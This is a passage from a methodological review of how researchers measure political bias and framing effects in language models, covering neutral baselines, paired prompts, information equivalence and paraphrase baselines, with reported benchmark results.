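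The other neutral question is "Are young moms happy?" The two liberal questions paired with it are about reproductive choice and whether people who talk of "family values" respect it. The mildly conservative question is about why the media oppose women having children young, and the charged conservative one is about why so many young women see children as a curse. The five questions don't share a single proposition, so the neutral one can't be a midpoint between opposing positions on it. Its subject is much closer to that of the conservative questions than to that of the liberal ones. It is also the only one a model could answer from research on wellbeing without touching a political dispute, and the other four all start from a contested assumption. If the neutral question gets a lower bias score than the others, the cause could be the change of subject, the missing assumption or the calmer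 tone.

The scoring also favours neutral questions. Two of the five faults are dismissing the user's political view and amplifying it, and a user who asks a neutral question has not expressed a view to dismiss or amplify. Some of the difference in scores between neutral and charged questions therefore comes from the scoring rules.

OpenAI also does not report having readers rate how strongly the questions lean. Without such ratings, the larger effect of charged liberal questions could mean either that the models are easier to pull in that direction or that the writers gave those questions a stronger slant. The comparison between old and new models avoids these problems because every model answered the same questions.

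### Borrowing survey questions

Survey organisations have spent decades trying to write questions that do not lead the respondent, and researchers can reuse those questions as neutral prompts. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing the Narrative* for POLI-SHIFT, a set of prompts for measuring how political wording changes models' answers. For their baseline, they took items from the national election studies of Britain, the United States and Australia and converted them to a five-point scale. They call these items "the closest available approximation to a neutral baseline" because the items avoid the partisan terms and assumptions in the slanted prompts.

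Established survey wording only approximates a neutral prompt. The experiments on forbidding and allowing speeches show that answers to a professional survey question can depend heavily on one ordinary verb. A topic also rarely has just one established wording. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, searched an archive of American polls for a standard question on gun control and found three. In 39 surveys, pollsters asked whether it is more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership. In 14 others they asked whether people favoured stricter gun laws, and in nine they set gun rights against controlling gun violence, which is surely easier to support than controlling ownership. The researchers then wrote a fourth version, which offers a choice between stricter gun control measures and broad Second Amendment rights.

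Adapting a survey question can also weaken the authority it gets from its source. Where a country's survey had too few items on a topic, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues adapted items from the other two countries' surveys. They asked the models the baseline questions only as multiple choice but also collected free-text answers to some of the slanted prompts, so those answers have no baseline in the same format.

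Small faults of this kind can change the conclusions. Prompts worded for one side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, and prompts worded for the other side moved them 0.23 points the opposite way. A baseline about a quarter of a point too low would account for the whole imbalance. Survey wording is most useful for comparing a model with the people who answered the same question, since any slant in the wording is present for both, even if they don't respond to it equally.

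### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues define neutrality for a model's answer by the reactions of people on opposing sides of an issue. They used their survey questions only to find out which side each participant was on. Let *s*₁ be the average approval an answer gets from one side, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s*₂ the average from the other. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one among them with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, a refusal that annoyed both sides equally would count as perfectly neutral.

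They tested the definition on 20 American issues with 7,434 participants, each of whom rated answers on four issues. Answers that GPT-5.4 wrote from the conservative side averaged 0.74 among participants on that side and 0.48 among their opponents. Its liberal answers averaged 0.75 among participants on the liberal side and 0.47 among their opponents. An answer with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 and 0.69 with the two groups, and it was the neutral answer under the definition on 60% of the issues. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. Grok's ordinary answers scored almost the same with both groups, at 0.60 and 0.61, but reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues.

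The definition makes neutrality measurable, but the result depends on which groups count as sides. Some participants objected to any mention of the opposing view. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for one that agreed with them, and a participant who read a two-sided answer on school vouchers wrote that the issue did not have two sides. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy, which is partly why the researchers chose disputes about values.

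Stray and colleagues did not put the prompts themselves through this test. They took most of them from Reddit, with two for each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against a policy. They used a language model to screen posts for political and emotional charge, searched by hand where it found too few, and lightly edited the posts they chose. In the screening instructions, the lowest level of political charge is described as "very neutral, survey-like", which is the same standard as in the previous definition. One prompt in the neutral group is "What is your opinion on social workers replacing the police?" The policy at issue was moving some police funding to social services, and many of its supporters would say that "replacing the police" misdescribes it. The researchers found no neutral post about school vouchers, so they wrote a question themselves.

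Answers to charged prompts got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, but that comparison depends on unvetted labels for the prompts. Researchers could have both sides rate the questions as well as the answers. A question that both sides accept would suit a public audit, where people have to trust the questions. Their acceptance still wouldn't show that the wording has no effect on a model's answers.

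### Wording from real use

Reddit posts are written by real people, but not to a chatbot. IssueBench, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2026, uses logs of real chatbot conversations to test models on the kind of request they get in practice. According to Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, it combines thousands of templates from those logs with hundreds of policy issues to make millions of prompts. A template such as "Write an essay about X" keeps a real user's phrasing, and X is replaced with the issue and, where needed, a stance.

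Typical requests are not necessarily neutral. Chalkidis sorted real immigration prompts from the same logs by stance and found 52 that favoured restricting immigration, 12 that favoured expanding it and 86 with no lean. An average over these prompts would thus include more than four restrictive requests for every expansive one. The logs held only four prompts about the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, because most of the logs predate it.

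Templates let the researcher fill these gaps with equal numbers of prompts for each side, but the prompts are less realistic because most real requests do not split cleanly into a reusable part and a topic. Combining the parts automatically can also produce positions that hardly anyone holds, such as "climate change is good" in IssueBench. IssueBench covers only requests for help with writing, where a model that argues for one side may just be doing what the user wanted.

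### The same model with two sets of neutral prompts

Chalkidis tested whether the method of building prompts changes the result. The prompts cover immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI, and the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Each topic has three kinds of request (for information, for an opinion and for help with writing) and three user stances, one neutral and one for each side. Chalkidis built two sets of 2,700 prompts, with 50 for each of the 54 combinations. The first set used templates from real requests and handwritten fillers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second from a description of the debate, lists of loaded terms and 20 real examples per topic. Chalkidis instructed it not to use loaded terms in neutral prompts and warned that terms from opposite sides do not cancel out.

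Three people and three language models ranked the prompts in each of 120 sets by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set had one real, one templated and one model-written prompt, and ties were allowed. The people gave real prompts an average rank of 1.25, model-written ones 1.26 and templated ones 1.53, where 1 is the most realistic. The language models gave real prompts an average rank of 1.71, model-written ones 1.56 and templated ones 2.26.

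The human ranking is weak evidence. The three people who ranked the prompts agreed little with one another (0.21 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), and 83% of their rankings contained a tie. Templated prompts were also bound to do badly, because the guidelines listed survey-like and formulaic phrasing as a sign that a prompt was not real and included a worked example with a prompt much like the templated ones ranked last.

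In a second task, two people labelled the stance of 150 prompts, and Chalkidis compared their labels with the intended ones. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.97 for model-written prompts, 0.84 for real ones and 0.69 for templated ones. The annotators read some fillers that were meant to be neutral as taking a side. For instance, they took "the severity of" climate change as a claim that it is severe.

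Before testing any model's answers, Chalkidis replaced the most suggestive fillers. The neutral filler for climate became "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and the one for Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". GPT-5.4 mini then answered both sets. Three other language models placed each answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between the two sides, and Chalkidis took the majority verdict. Subtracting 3 from the average gives the model's lean, which can run from −2 to +2. With neutral prompts on two of the topics, the results were:

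| Topic and request | Templated | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate, opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate, writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Ukraine, information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Ukraine, opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Ukraine, writing | +1.36 | +0.02 |

Negative figures on climate mean the answers favoured urgent action, and positive figures on Ukraine mean they favoured Ukraine. The right-hand column shows that the model has a mild view on climate and hardly any on Ukraine, though the left-hand column alone would suggest strong views on both.

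Across the 18 combinations of topic and request with a neutral user, GPT-5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from the centre when the prompts were templated and 0.07 points when a model wrote them. The templated prompts produced the larger lean in 14 of the 18 combinations (p = 0.001). The combinations share six topics, so they are not fully independent, but xAI's Grok 4.3 showed the same pattern, with averages of 0.36 and 0.05. Climate and Ukraine account for 85% of the total difference between the two methods for GPT-5.4 mini. On the other four topics, the methods differed by about 0.09 points on average. When the prompts took a side, the methods differed by 0.41 points, about as much as in the neutral condition, but not in a consistent direction.

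The choice of baseline also determines which frame appears to have an effect. In requests for information about climate, templated prompts produced a lean of −1.63 when they favoured urgency, −1.63 when they were neutral, and +0.13 when they favoured moderation. Relative to the neutral prompts, the urgency frame has no effect, and the moderation frame accounts for the whole gap of 1.76 points. With model-written prompts, the lean was −0.78 for urgency, −0.39 for neutral and −0.02 for moderation, so the gap of 0.76 splits almost evenly, with 0.39 from the urgency frame and 0.37 from the moderation frame.

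Chalkidis attributes the difference mainly to the fillers. The same filler had to fit 50 templates and three stances, and phrases that can do this tend to suggest a view. "The appropriate policy response" seems to have implied to the model that the problem is serious, and "invasion" that the act was unjustified. Some templates may have added to the effect, since Chalkidis combined the neutral fillers with every template, including opinion templates such as "Should we be afraid of X?" and "Who is to blame for X?" But the templates can't be the whole explanation, because the lean on climate was even larger for information requests, whose templates are milder.

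The two sets also differ in what the user wants to know. Neutral prompts from Claude include "What was the Kyoto Protocol?" and a request to explain the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 agreement on Ukraine's security. A straightforward answer to either would score as neutral whatever the model's leanings. The templated prompts ask about the whole dispute, as in "What is your take on" climate change and the right response to it. A lean close to zero on Claude's prompts may therefore partly reflect their narrower questions.

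Two careful ways of writing neutral prompts gave different results for the same model, so a report on a model's political stance has to include how its prompts were made. Chalkidis also concludes that templates overstate the model's leaning. That may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker, because it assumes that the model-written prompts come closer to the model's true default, and the study has no independent measure of that default.

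### Matching the definition to the question

None of the seven definitions suits every framing experiment. Each keeps certain things constant, and a study can rely on it for questions that depend only on those things.

| Definition of neutral | What it holds fixed | Research question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt without the cue | The task and its material | How much does adding this cue change the answers? |
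| Options and payoffs without a story | The structure of the decision | Does the model respond to the payoffs or to familiar labels? |
| An empty input such as "N/A" | The layout, examples and answer labels | Does the model favour one label whatever the content? |
| A midpoint chosen by the writer | The broad topic | Which of several models holds up better on the same slanted questions? |
| Established survey wording | The question that people answered | How do the model's answers compare with those of the public? |
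| Approval from both sides | The standard that opposing groups apply | Will people who disagree accept the answer, or the question, as fair? |
| Wording from real use | The way users phrase requests | What do users get when they bring up this issue? |

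## How paired prompts bring in the researcher's own framing

All seven definitions require someone to write or choose a neutral prompt. A researcher can skip that step by writing two prompts from opposing sides and comparing the model's responses. If the model writes a full essay for one side and only an outline for the other, the researcher can see the imbalance without knowing what a neutral prompt would look like. This method appeals to people who doubt that neutrality is attainable. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true political neutrality in AI impossible and sets out eight techniques for approximating it.

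The pair still needs an assumption, which is that the two prompts are mirror images. Let *d* be the measured difference in treatment, *b* the model's bias, and *m* the difference that a perfectly fair model would still show because the prompts are not true opposites. Then:

*d* = *b* + *m*

The experimenter observes only *d*. Averaging over many pairs removes *m* if the mismatches fall at random on both sides, but not if the same few people wrote all the pairs and their mismatches tend to fall on the same side.

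### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test called Paired Prompts. Each of its 1,350 pairs contains one request from each side of a dispute. The pairs cover nine types of task and 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story and summarising the research behind a view.

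Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, graded the responses on three criteria. For even-handedness, it compared the two responses in a pair and decided whether one was better or both were similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes when the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half. The other two criteria, applied to each response separately, are whether it acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether it refuses the request.

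Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed in 97% of prompt pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The models did not all run with comparable system prompts, which could account for some of these differences.

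A model that favoured the left in every failed pair would get the same even-handedness score as one whose failures split evenly between left and right. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore shows that it often treated the two sides unequally, but not which side it favoured.

Anthropic checked the grading by having other models repeat part of it. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus 4.1. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes the largest disagreement, over Llama 4, to different ideas of equal treatment. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely observed that the issue was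 complex, but Claude failed it.

Agreement between graders doesn't show that the prompts match. Suppose the two prompts in a pair are requests for the research behind opposing claims, and one claim has much more research than the other. An accurate model will give a stronger answer for that claim. The grading instructions list statistics and expert testimony among the things to compare, so the grader may well count the difference as bias. In the notation above, *m* is not zero. The problem is probably smaller for requests for funny stories.

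Anthropic also acknowledges that the test covers a single exchange, concentrates on the United States and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much the public cares about it. The company adds that further requirements for similarity would eventually make every model fail, so choosing the criteria means judging how much similarity is enough.

### Who decides that two subjects correspond

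Most of Anthropic's pairs contrast two positions on one issue. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two subjects instead. Its Polarized Contrastive Pairs use 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Islam and Christianity. Each subject goes into five templates, such as "Argue that X is Y", where Y is "good", "bad", "right" or "wrong", which makes 1,000 paired queries.

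For Sentiment Consistency, GPT-5.5 compared the two answers in a pair against a list of 38 rhetorical techniques and scored how differently they treated the two subjects. For Helpfulness Consistency, it scored how fully each answer followed the prompt. Both scores are necessary because a model could treat every subject alike by hedging about all of them.

Phan and colleagues chose the pairs by hand, as recognisable counterparts in American and Western politics. Some pairs are easier to accept than others. Obama and Reagan were both two-term presidents, but a researcher could as reasonably have matched Reagan with Bill Clinton, which would have given an honest critic a different record to criticise. Gun control, a policy, is paired with Second Amendment rights, a constitutional guarantee, though many Americans support both.

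The templates create a bigger problem for the pair of "systemic racism", coded as left, and "rugged individualism", coded as right. They produce a request to argue that systemic racism is good. Hardly anyone on the left would make that request, because the left uses the term for something it wants to end. A fair model would respond very differently to a request to argue that rugged individualism is good, and the judge might score the difference as bias.

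The list of 38 techniques includes false balance, or giving equal weight to unequal arguments. To identify it, the judge must decide which arguments are unequal, and paired prompts were meant to avoid that kind of decision.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% on Sentiment Consistency, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. Phan and colleagues also ran newer models on Anthropic's pairs, and both of these models scored 90% for even-handedness. The tests differ in their subjects, their templates and what they count as a fault, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Someone could therefore call the same model fair or unfair, depending on the test.

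A mismatch can also carry over into training. Phan and colleagues had a model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each training topic, then rewarded another model, Qwen3-14B, for answers that fell midway between them. Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. They warn that if the left and right answers are lopsided, the trained model learns a slanted midpoint as balance.

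Researchers can try to write down what symmetry requires. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for generating 2,000 left, right and neutral questions. The instructions forbid making one side consistently more hostile or emotional, or tying the left to compassion and the right to punishment. They end with a list of things to verify, including the number of questions, duplicates, question marks and a rough balance among the three categories. The list omits tone, which, unlike the other items, can't be checked by counting.

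### Information equivalence

Political scientists have a more exact way to say what goes wrong with a mismatched pair. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, consider experiments that vary one fact in a story to see how people react to that fact. The two versions are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else. Let *Z* be 1 for readers of one version and 0 for readers of the other, and let *B*ᵢ be person *i*'s beliefs about the background of the story. The condition is:

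*B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0) for every person *i*

Sher and McKenzie's work on half-full glasses applies a similar test to two wordings of the same fact.

The condition fails easily. Dafoe and colleagues gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons. In the basic version, some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They then answered questions about what the country had been like ten years earlier. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it had been rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. The two groups differed significantly on every background question. Random assignment does not prevent this, because even similar groups can draw different conclusions from different texts.

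Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling readers that the situation was general, not about a specific country, had little effect. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion or race. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed democratic. Its president was shot and either survived, or died and the army took power.

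### "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants"

A pair of prompts might ask whether a government should let certain people apply for legal residence. One prompt calls them "undocumented migrants" and the other calls them "illegal immigrants". The phrases differ in at least three ways.

| | "Undocumented migrants" | "Illegal immigrants" |
|---|---|---|
| Connotation | Missing paperwork | Breaking the law |
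| Implied speaker | Someone who favours leniency | Someone who favours enforcement |
| Implied facts | People without papers, perhaps still on the move | People who entered unlawfully and settled |

Each difference could change the answer for a different reason. The harsher connotation could make a model less sympathetic to the same people. The implied speaker could lead it to guess the user's politics and agree with them. The implied facts could lead it to picture different people, in which case different answers would not be inconsistent.

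Bayes' rule shows how much a label can reveal about the user. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people who favour enforcement and 20% of people who favour leniency say "illegal immigrants", while everyone else in both groups says "undocumented migrants". A model that starts with even odds should put the probability that the user favours enforcement at 78% after reading "illegal immigrants" (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2)) and at 27% after reading "undocumented migrants" (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8)).

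Whether this spoils the experiment depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Dafoe and colleagues treat studies of wording itself, such as calling a programme "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", as the simpler case, because the words are the object of study. A researcher can claim that the phrase "illegal immigrants" changes a model's answers without information equivalence, but needs it to claim that the model judges the same people more harshly under that name. The pair of prompts alone can't establish the second claim.

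Telling the model that the wording was chosen at random may not help, because telling participants this did not shrink the framing effect in Leong's experiment. Stating how the people arrived and how long they have stayed would keep some of the implied facts the same in both prompts, but the model could still guess the user's politics from the wording.

### Circumstances that the model supplies

Language models make the problem worse. A person taking a pricing survey has a shopping history that the survey can't change, but a model playing a shopper produces one to fit the prompt. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) gave GPT-4o mini 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, and had it fill in what the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher past prices, higher prices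 for rival products, and longer times until expiry.

These guesses would be sensible in an ordinary shop, where a high price today suggests high prices last month, but they ruin an experiment that is supposed to vary only one price. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, demand fell as prices rose. GPT-4o mini's simulated demand instead rose at first and then fell, perhaps because a very low price suggested that something else about the product or the shop had also changed.

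Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $5" might mean that an experimenter set the price at $5 and changed nothing else, or that the customer has come across a shop that charges $5, which is a clue to what kind of shop it is. The two readings have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can be right about both from the same text.

A political label is ambiguous in the same way. A prompt about "illegal immigrants" can be read as a request to consider these people under that name, or as a question from the sort of person who uses it. Experimenters usually intend the first reading, but a model trained on real conversations can reasonably respond to the second.

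Adding detail to the prompts helped Gui and Toubia only up to a point. Describing the customers' demographics improved the simulated demand curve. But when the prompt also fixed the price of a rival product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Mentioning the rival's price had made that price the deciding factor, which it rarely is for real shoppers. In another test, they added up to 30 personal characteristics in stages, and the predictions became more accurate at first, then less accurate.

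Their preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price was randomly drawn. This reduced prediction errors by 1% to more than 60% across a series of OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1. However, the new instruction also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement.

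Telling the model that the wording was chosen at random also suits pricing studies better than framing studies. If a prompt explains that a coin toss decided between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", the model has less reason to infer anything from the phrase. But real users don't add such explanations, so researchers would learn little about the answers those users get.

### POLI-SHIFT's terminology and premises

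POLI-SHIFT, the set of political prompts whose survey baseline appeared in the previous section, is a large recent test of such labels. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues preregistered the test, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three were closed models that the researchers added after preregistration.

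In the terminology treatment, the two prompts in each pair ask the same question but swap the contested terms. In the premise treatment, each side's prompts start from an assumption that favours that side. The models answered some prompts on a five-point agreement scale and others in up to 50 words of free text, which three language models rated on a five-point scale of political stance.

All ten models' answers moved towards the side that the prompt favoured, under both the terminology and the premise treatments. Averaged across models and both formats, answers to the two sides' prompts differed by 0.74 points for terminology and 1.14 points for premises. The terminology effect was largest on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest on immigration (0.28), the topic of the worked example above.

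Changing the terminology reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. For the open-weight models, the rate was 24.0% in multiple choice and 9.8% in free text, and the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model did the scoring. The closed models' average comes largely from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs. The other two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, hardly ever did so in that format (0.9% of pairs or fewer).

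Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a language model draft the pairs and then reviewed them. In one pair, the first version is that Britain should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". In the second, the assistance goes to "the Kiev regime", and the cause is "Russia's special military operation". The policy is the same, but the word "unprovoked" blames Russia, which gives anyone who accepts it an additional reason to favour assistance.

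In the preregistration, the researchers assumed that both prompts in each pair would have the same meaning. In the paper, they claim only that the question's target stays the same, and they count the terms' different implications as part of the signal under test. The terminology result is therefore a sound finding about loaded wording, but it doesn't show that the models gave different answers to prompts with the same content.

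A third treatment suggests that the implied speaker may account for much of the effect. The prompts kept the survey questions unchanged but began with a short biography of the user. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points among the open-weight models in this part of the study, and by 0.61 and 0.68 points for the two closed ones. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. If models infer a user's politics from a phrase like "the Kiev regime", the terminology effect could be sizeable even if the phrase did not change their view of the war. POLI-SHIFT was not designed to separate these explanations.

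The statements in the premise pairs mirror each other less closely. On immigration, one statement is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, while one for the other side is that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. Both could be true, so a model can agree with both without contradiction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues state that the premise prompts are independent formulations and that the treatment does not isolate a minimal change.

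The scoring adds a complication in the multiple-choice format. Let *P* be a model's average agreement with one side's statements, from 1 to 5, and *A* its average agreement with the other side's. The researchers reverse the second score, so that 5 becomes 1, and subtract:

premise effect = *P* − (6 − *A*) = *P* + *A* − 6

The premise effect is positive whenever average agreement across all the statements is above 3, the middle of the scale. A model that has no political leaning but tends to agree would therefore show a premise effect. The largest premise effect in this format, 1.26 points for Qwen 3.6 27B, corresponds to average agreement of 3.63, between neutral and "agree". The terminology effect doesn't have this problem, because both versions propose the same policy and a tendency to agree raises both scores equally.

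In the free-text format, the prompts ask how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive, or how immigration depresses wages. A short, direct answer to either will explain the claim, and a judge may reasonably rate it as supporting the claim. The effect among open-weight models in this format ranged from 1.02 to 2.21 points. The researchers acknowledge that some of this effect may come from models engaging with the premise rather than changing the position they express.

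### Pairs whose relation logic settles

For some pairs, logic determines how the two answers should relate. If A is better than B, then B is worse than A, and a model that accepts one statement and rejects the other has made a mistake. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, use this example to explain framing, but the pairs in their own material are less strictly related. They treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as one stereotype in two frames, although a person can be both emotional and rational. They also looked for opposites to 95 prompts about stereotypes and found that only 52 could be inverted, which limited the stereotypes they could test.

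When one prompt proposes an action and the other proposes not doing it, a model's rates of agreement with the two should add up to 100%. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each followed by a proposal that someone should or should not do something. Each model had to agree or disagree with each version 30 times. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. A model that agrees with "he should rob the store" in 30% of runs should agree with "he should not rob the store" in 70%.

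Elkins and Chun report the results as rates of endorsing the action, with disagreement with "should not" counted as endorsement. On that measure, endorsement by four small open-weight models rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". Converting the figures back into rates of agreement gives this table:

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
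| Small open-weight | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models rejected both proposals about three quarters of the time. This is clearly inconsistent, but it looks more like a tendency to disagree than support for robbery. The endorsement rate reached 100% with wording of the form "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". That wording also mentions the goal and adds a condition, so Elkins and Chun do not attribute the result to negation alone.

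Human annotators who read 198 of the responses found the same weakness in the scoring. They judged that 39 of the 102 responses scored as endorsements were not endorsements, and that 25 of those 39 opposed the action. In the robbery dilemma, US commercial models agreed with "should not" only 2% of the time. Some may have answered "disagree" to reject the robbery itself, since the prompt did not define what "agree" and "disagree" referred to. Based on the annotators' labels, estimated endorsement across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not".

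"He should" and "he should not" can't both be true, but both are false if the action is optional. Someone who thinks reporting a colleague is optional could therefore reject both statements. The annotators found only one response of this kind, so Elkins and Chun conclude that such responses don't explain the results.

A negation pair can't test whether loaded wording affects a model. If both halves contain the phrase "illegal immigrants", the phrase can push the model towards the same verdict in each, and the two answers will still be consistent. A model that gives extreme answers can also pass, as long as its answers to both versions agree. And few political disputes are between a statement and its negation. The negation of "socialism is good" is "socialism is not good", which a critic of capitalism could also accept.

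## Comparing a framing effect with the effect of harmless rewording

A mismatch between paired prompts would be easier to judge if researchers knew how much a model's answers change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this change, called the paraphrase baseline, and testing whether the factor under study produces larger changes. They use this baseline instead of looking for a single neutral prompt.

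One experiment used 919 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. A small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the gender was swapped, and in 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased and the gender was left alone. The first rate would look like gender bias on its own, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.272).

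### Compound treatments

Replacing "he" with "she" throughout a case changes the patient from a man to a woman, but it also changes the wording of the prompt, which can affect a model's response for reasons unrelated to gender. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the edit as a compound treatment. It changes several things at once, so researchers can't attribute its effect to any one of them.

The term "compound treatment" comes from causal inference, the study of how to identify causes from data, where it means a treatment that can take many forms. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses the example of preventing obesity. Dieting and surgery can both prevent obesity but may affect health differently, so "the effect of preventing obesity" is not a single quantity.

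VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, set out the assumption that would remove this difficulty. Let *Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*) be the outcome for person *j* after treatment *a* in version *k*. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that:

*Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*) = *Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*′) for every person *j*, every treatment *a* and any two versions *k* and *k*′

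They illustrate this with surgery. The effect of surgery is well defined if a patient would do equally well with any surgeon. If some surgeons are better, the effect depends on who operates, although a patient who can't choose the surgeon may still want to know the average effect.

For prompts, *j* is a test item, *a* is the fact or frame, and *k* is the wording that conveys it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of political candidate descriptions, which can mention military service in many ways. The assumption fails if a model's answer depends on which of these wordings is used. That can happen even when the wordings are information equivalent, because a model may respond to the words themselves as well as to what they imply.

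Having a model generate the two versions doesn't help either. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that steering a text towards one concept may change other parts of it. Comparing the average responses to two groups of texts then correctly estimates the concept's effect only if those other parts don't differ systematically between the groups.

Researchers can refine the edit until its versions no longer differ in effect. They can also repeat the experiment in other wordings. Zhang and colleagues did this for their gain and loss frames by writing a conversational version of each test scenario by hand. Two of them checked that the facts had not changed, and the framing effect remained. Yang and colleagues instead test whether the targeted edit changes answers more, on average, than a harmless edit of the same size.

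### Matching the size of the edits

The researchers make a targeted edit to a prompt, such as a gender swap, and count the share of tokens (words or word fragments) it changes. They then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they keep the paraphrase that comes closest to the target share without exceeding it. The model under test answers the original, edited and paraphrased prompts. The researchers measure how far the answers to the edited and paraphrased prompts are from the answer to the original, and test whether the targeted edit moved the answer further than the paraphrase did.

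A framing edit should be compared with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text, because larger paraphrases can change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases at five levels, from 5% to 60% of tokens, and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether each patient could manage at home. The share of answers that changed rose from about 6% at the lowest level to 14% at the highest. For a question about whether the patient should visit a clinic, it rose from 5% to 13%. Comparing a one-word frame with a paraphrase of the whole prompt would therefore make the framing effect look too small, while using a one-word paraphrase as the baseline for a full rewrite would exaggerate it.

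Small edits are easy to match with a paraphrase of similar size. In the main medical experiment, 196 of the 200 paraphrases for gender edits were within tolerance. When the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within tolerance, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. A paraphrase that changes too few words probably changes too few answers as well, which can exaggerate the effect of the targeted edit but can't explain a finding of no difference.

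### How much answers change and in which direction

The simplest measure of change is the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's chosen answer differs between two versions of a prompt. It misses any change in probability that leaves the same answer on top. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities themselves. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of the answer options under two prompts, and *M* is their average, then:

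JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

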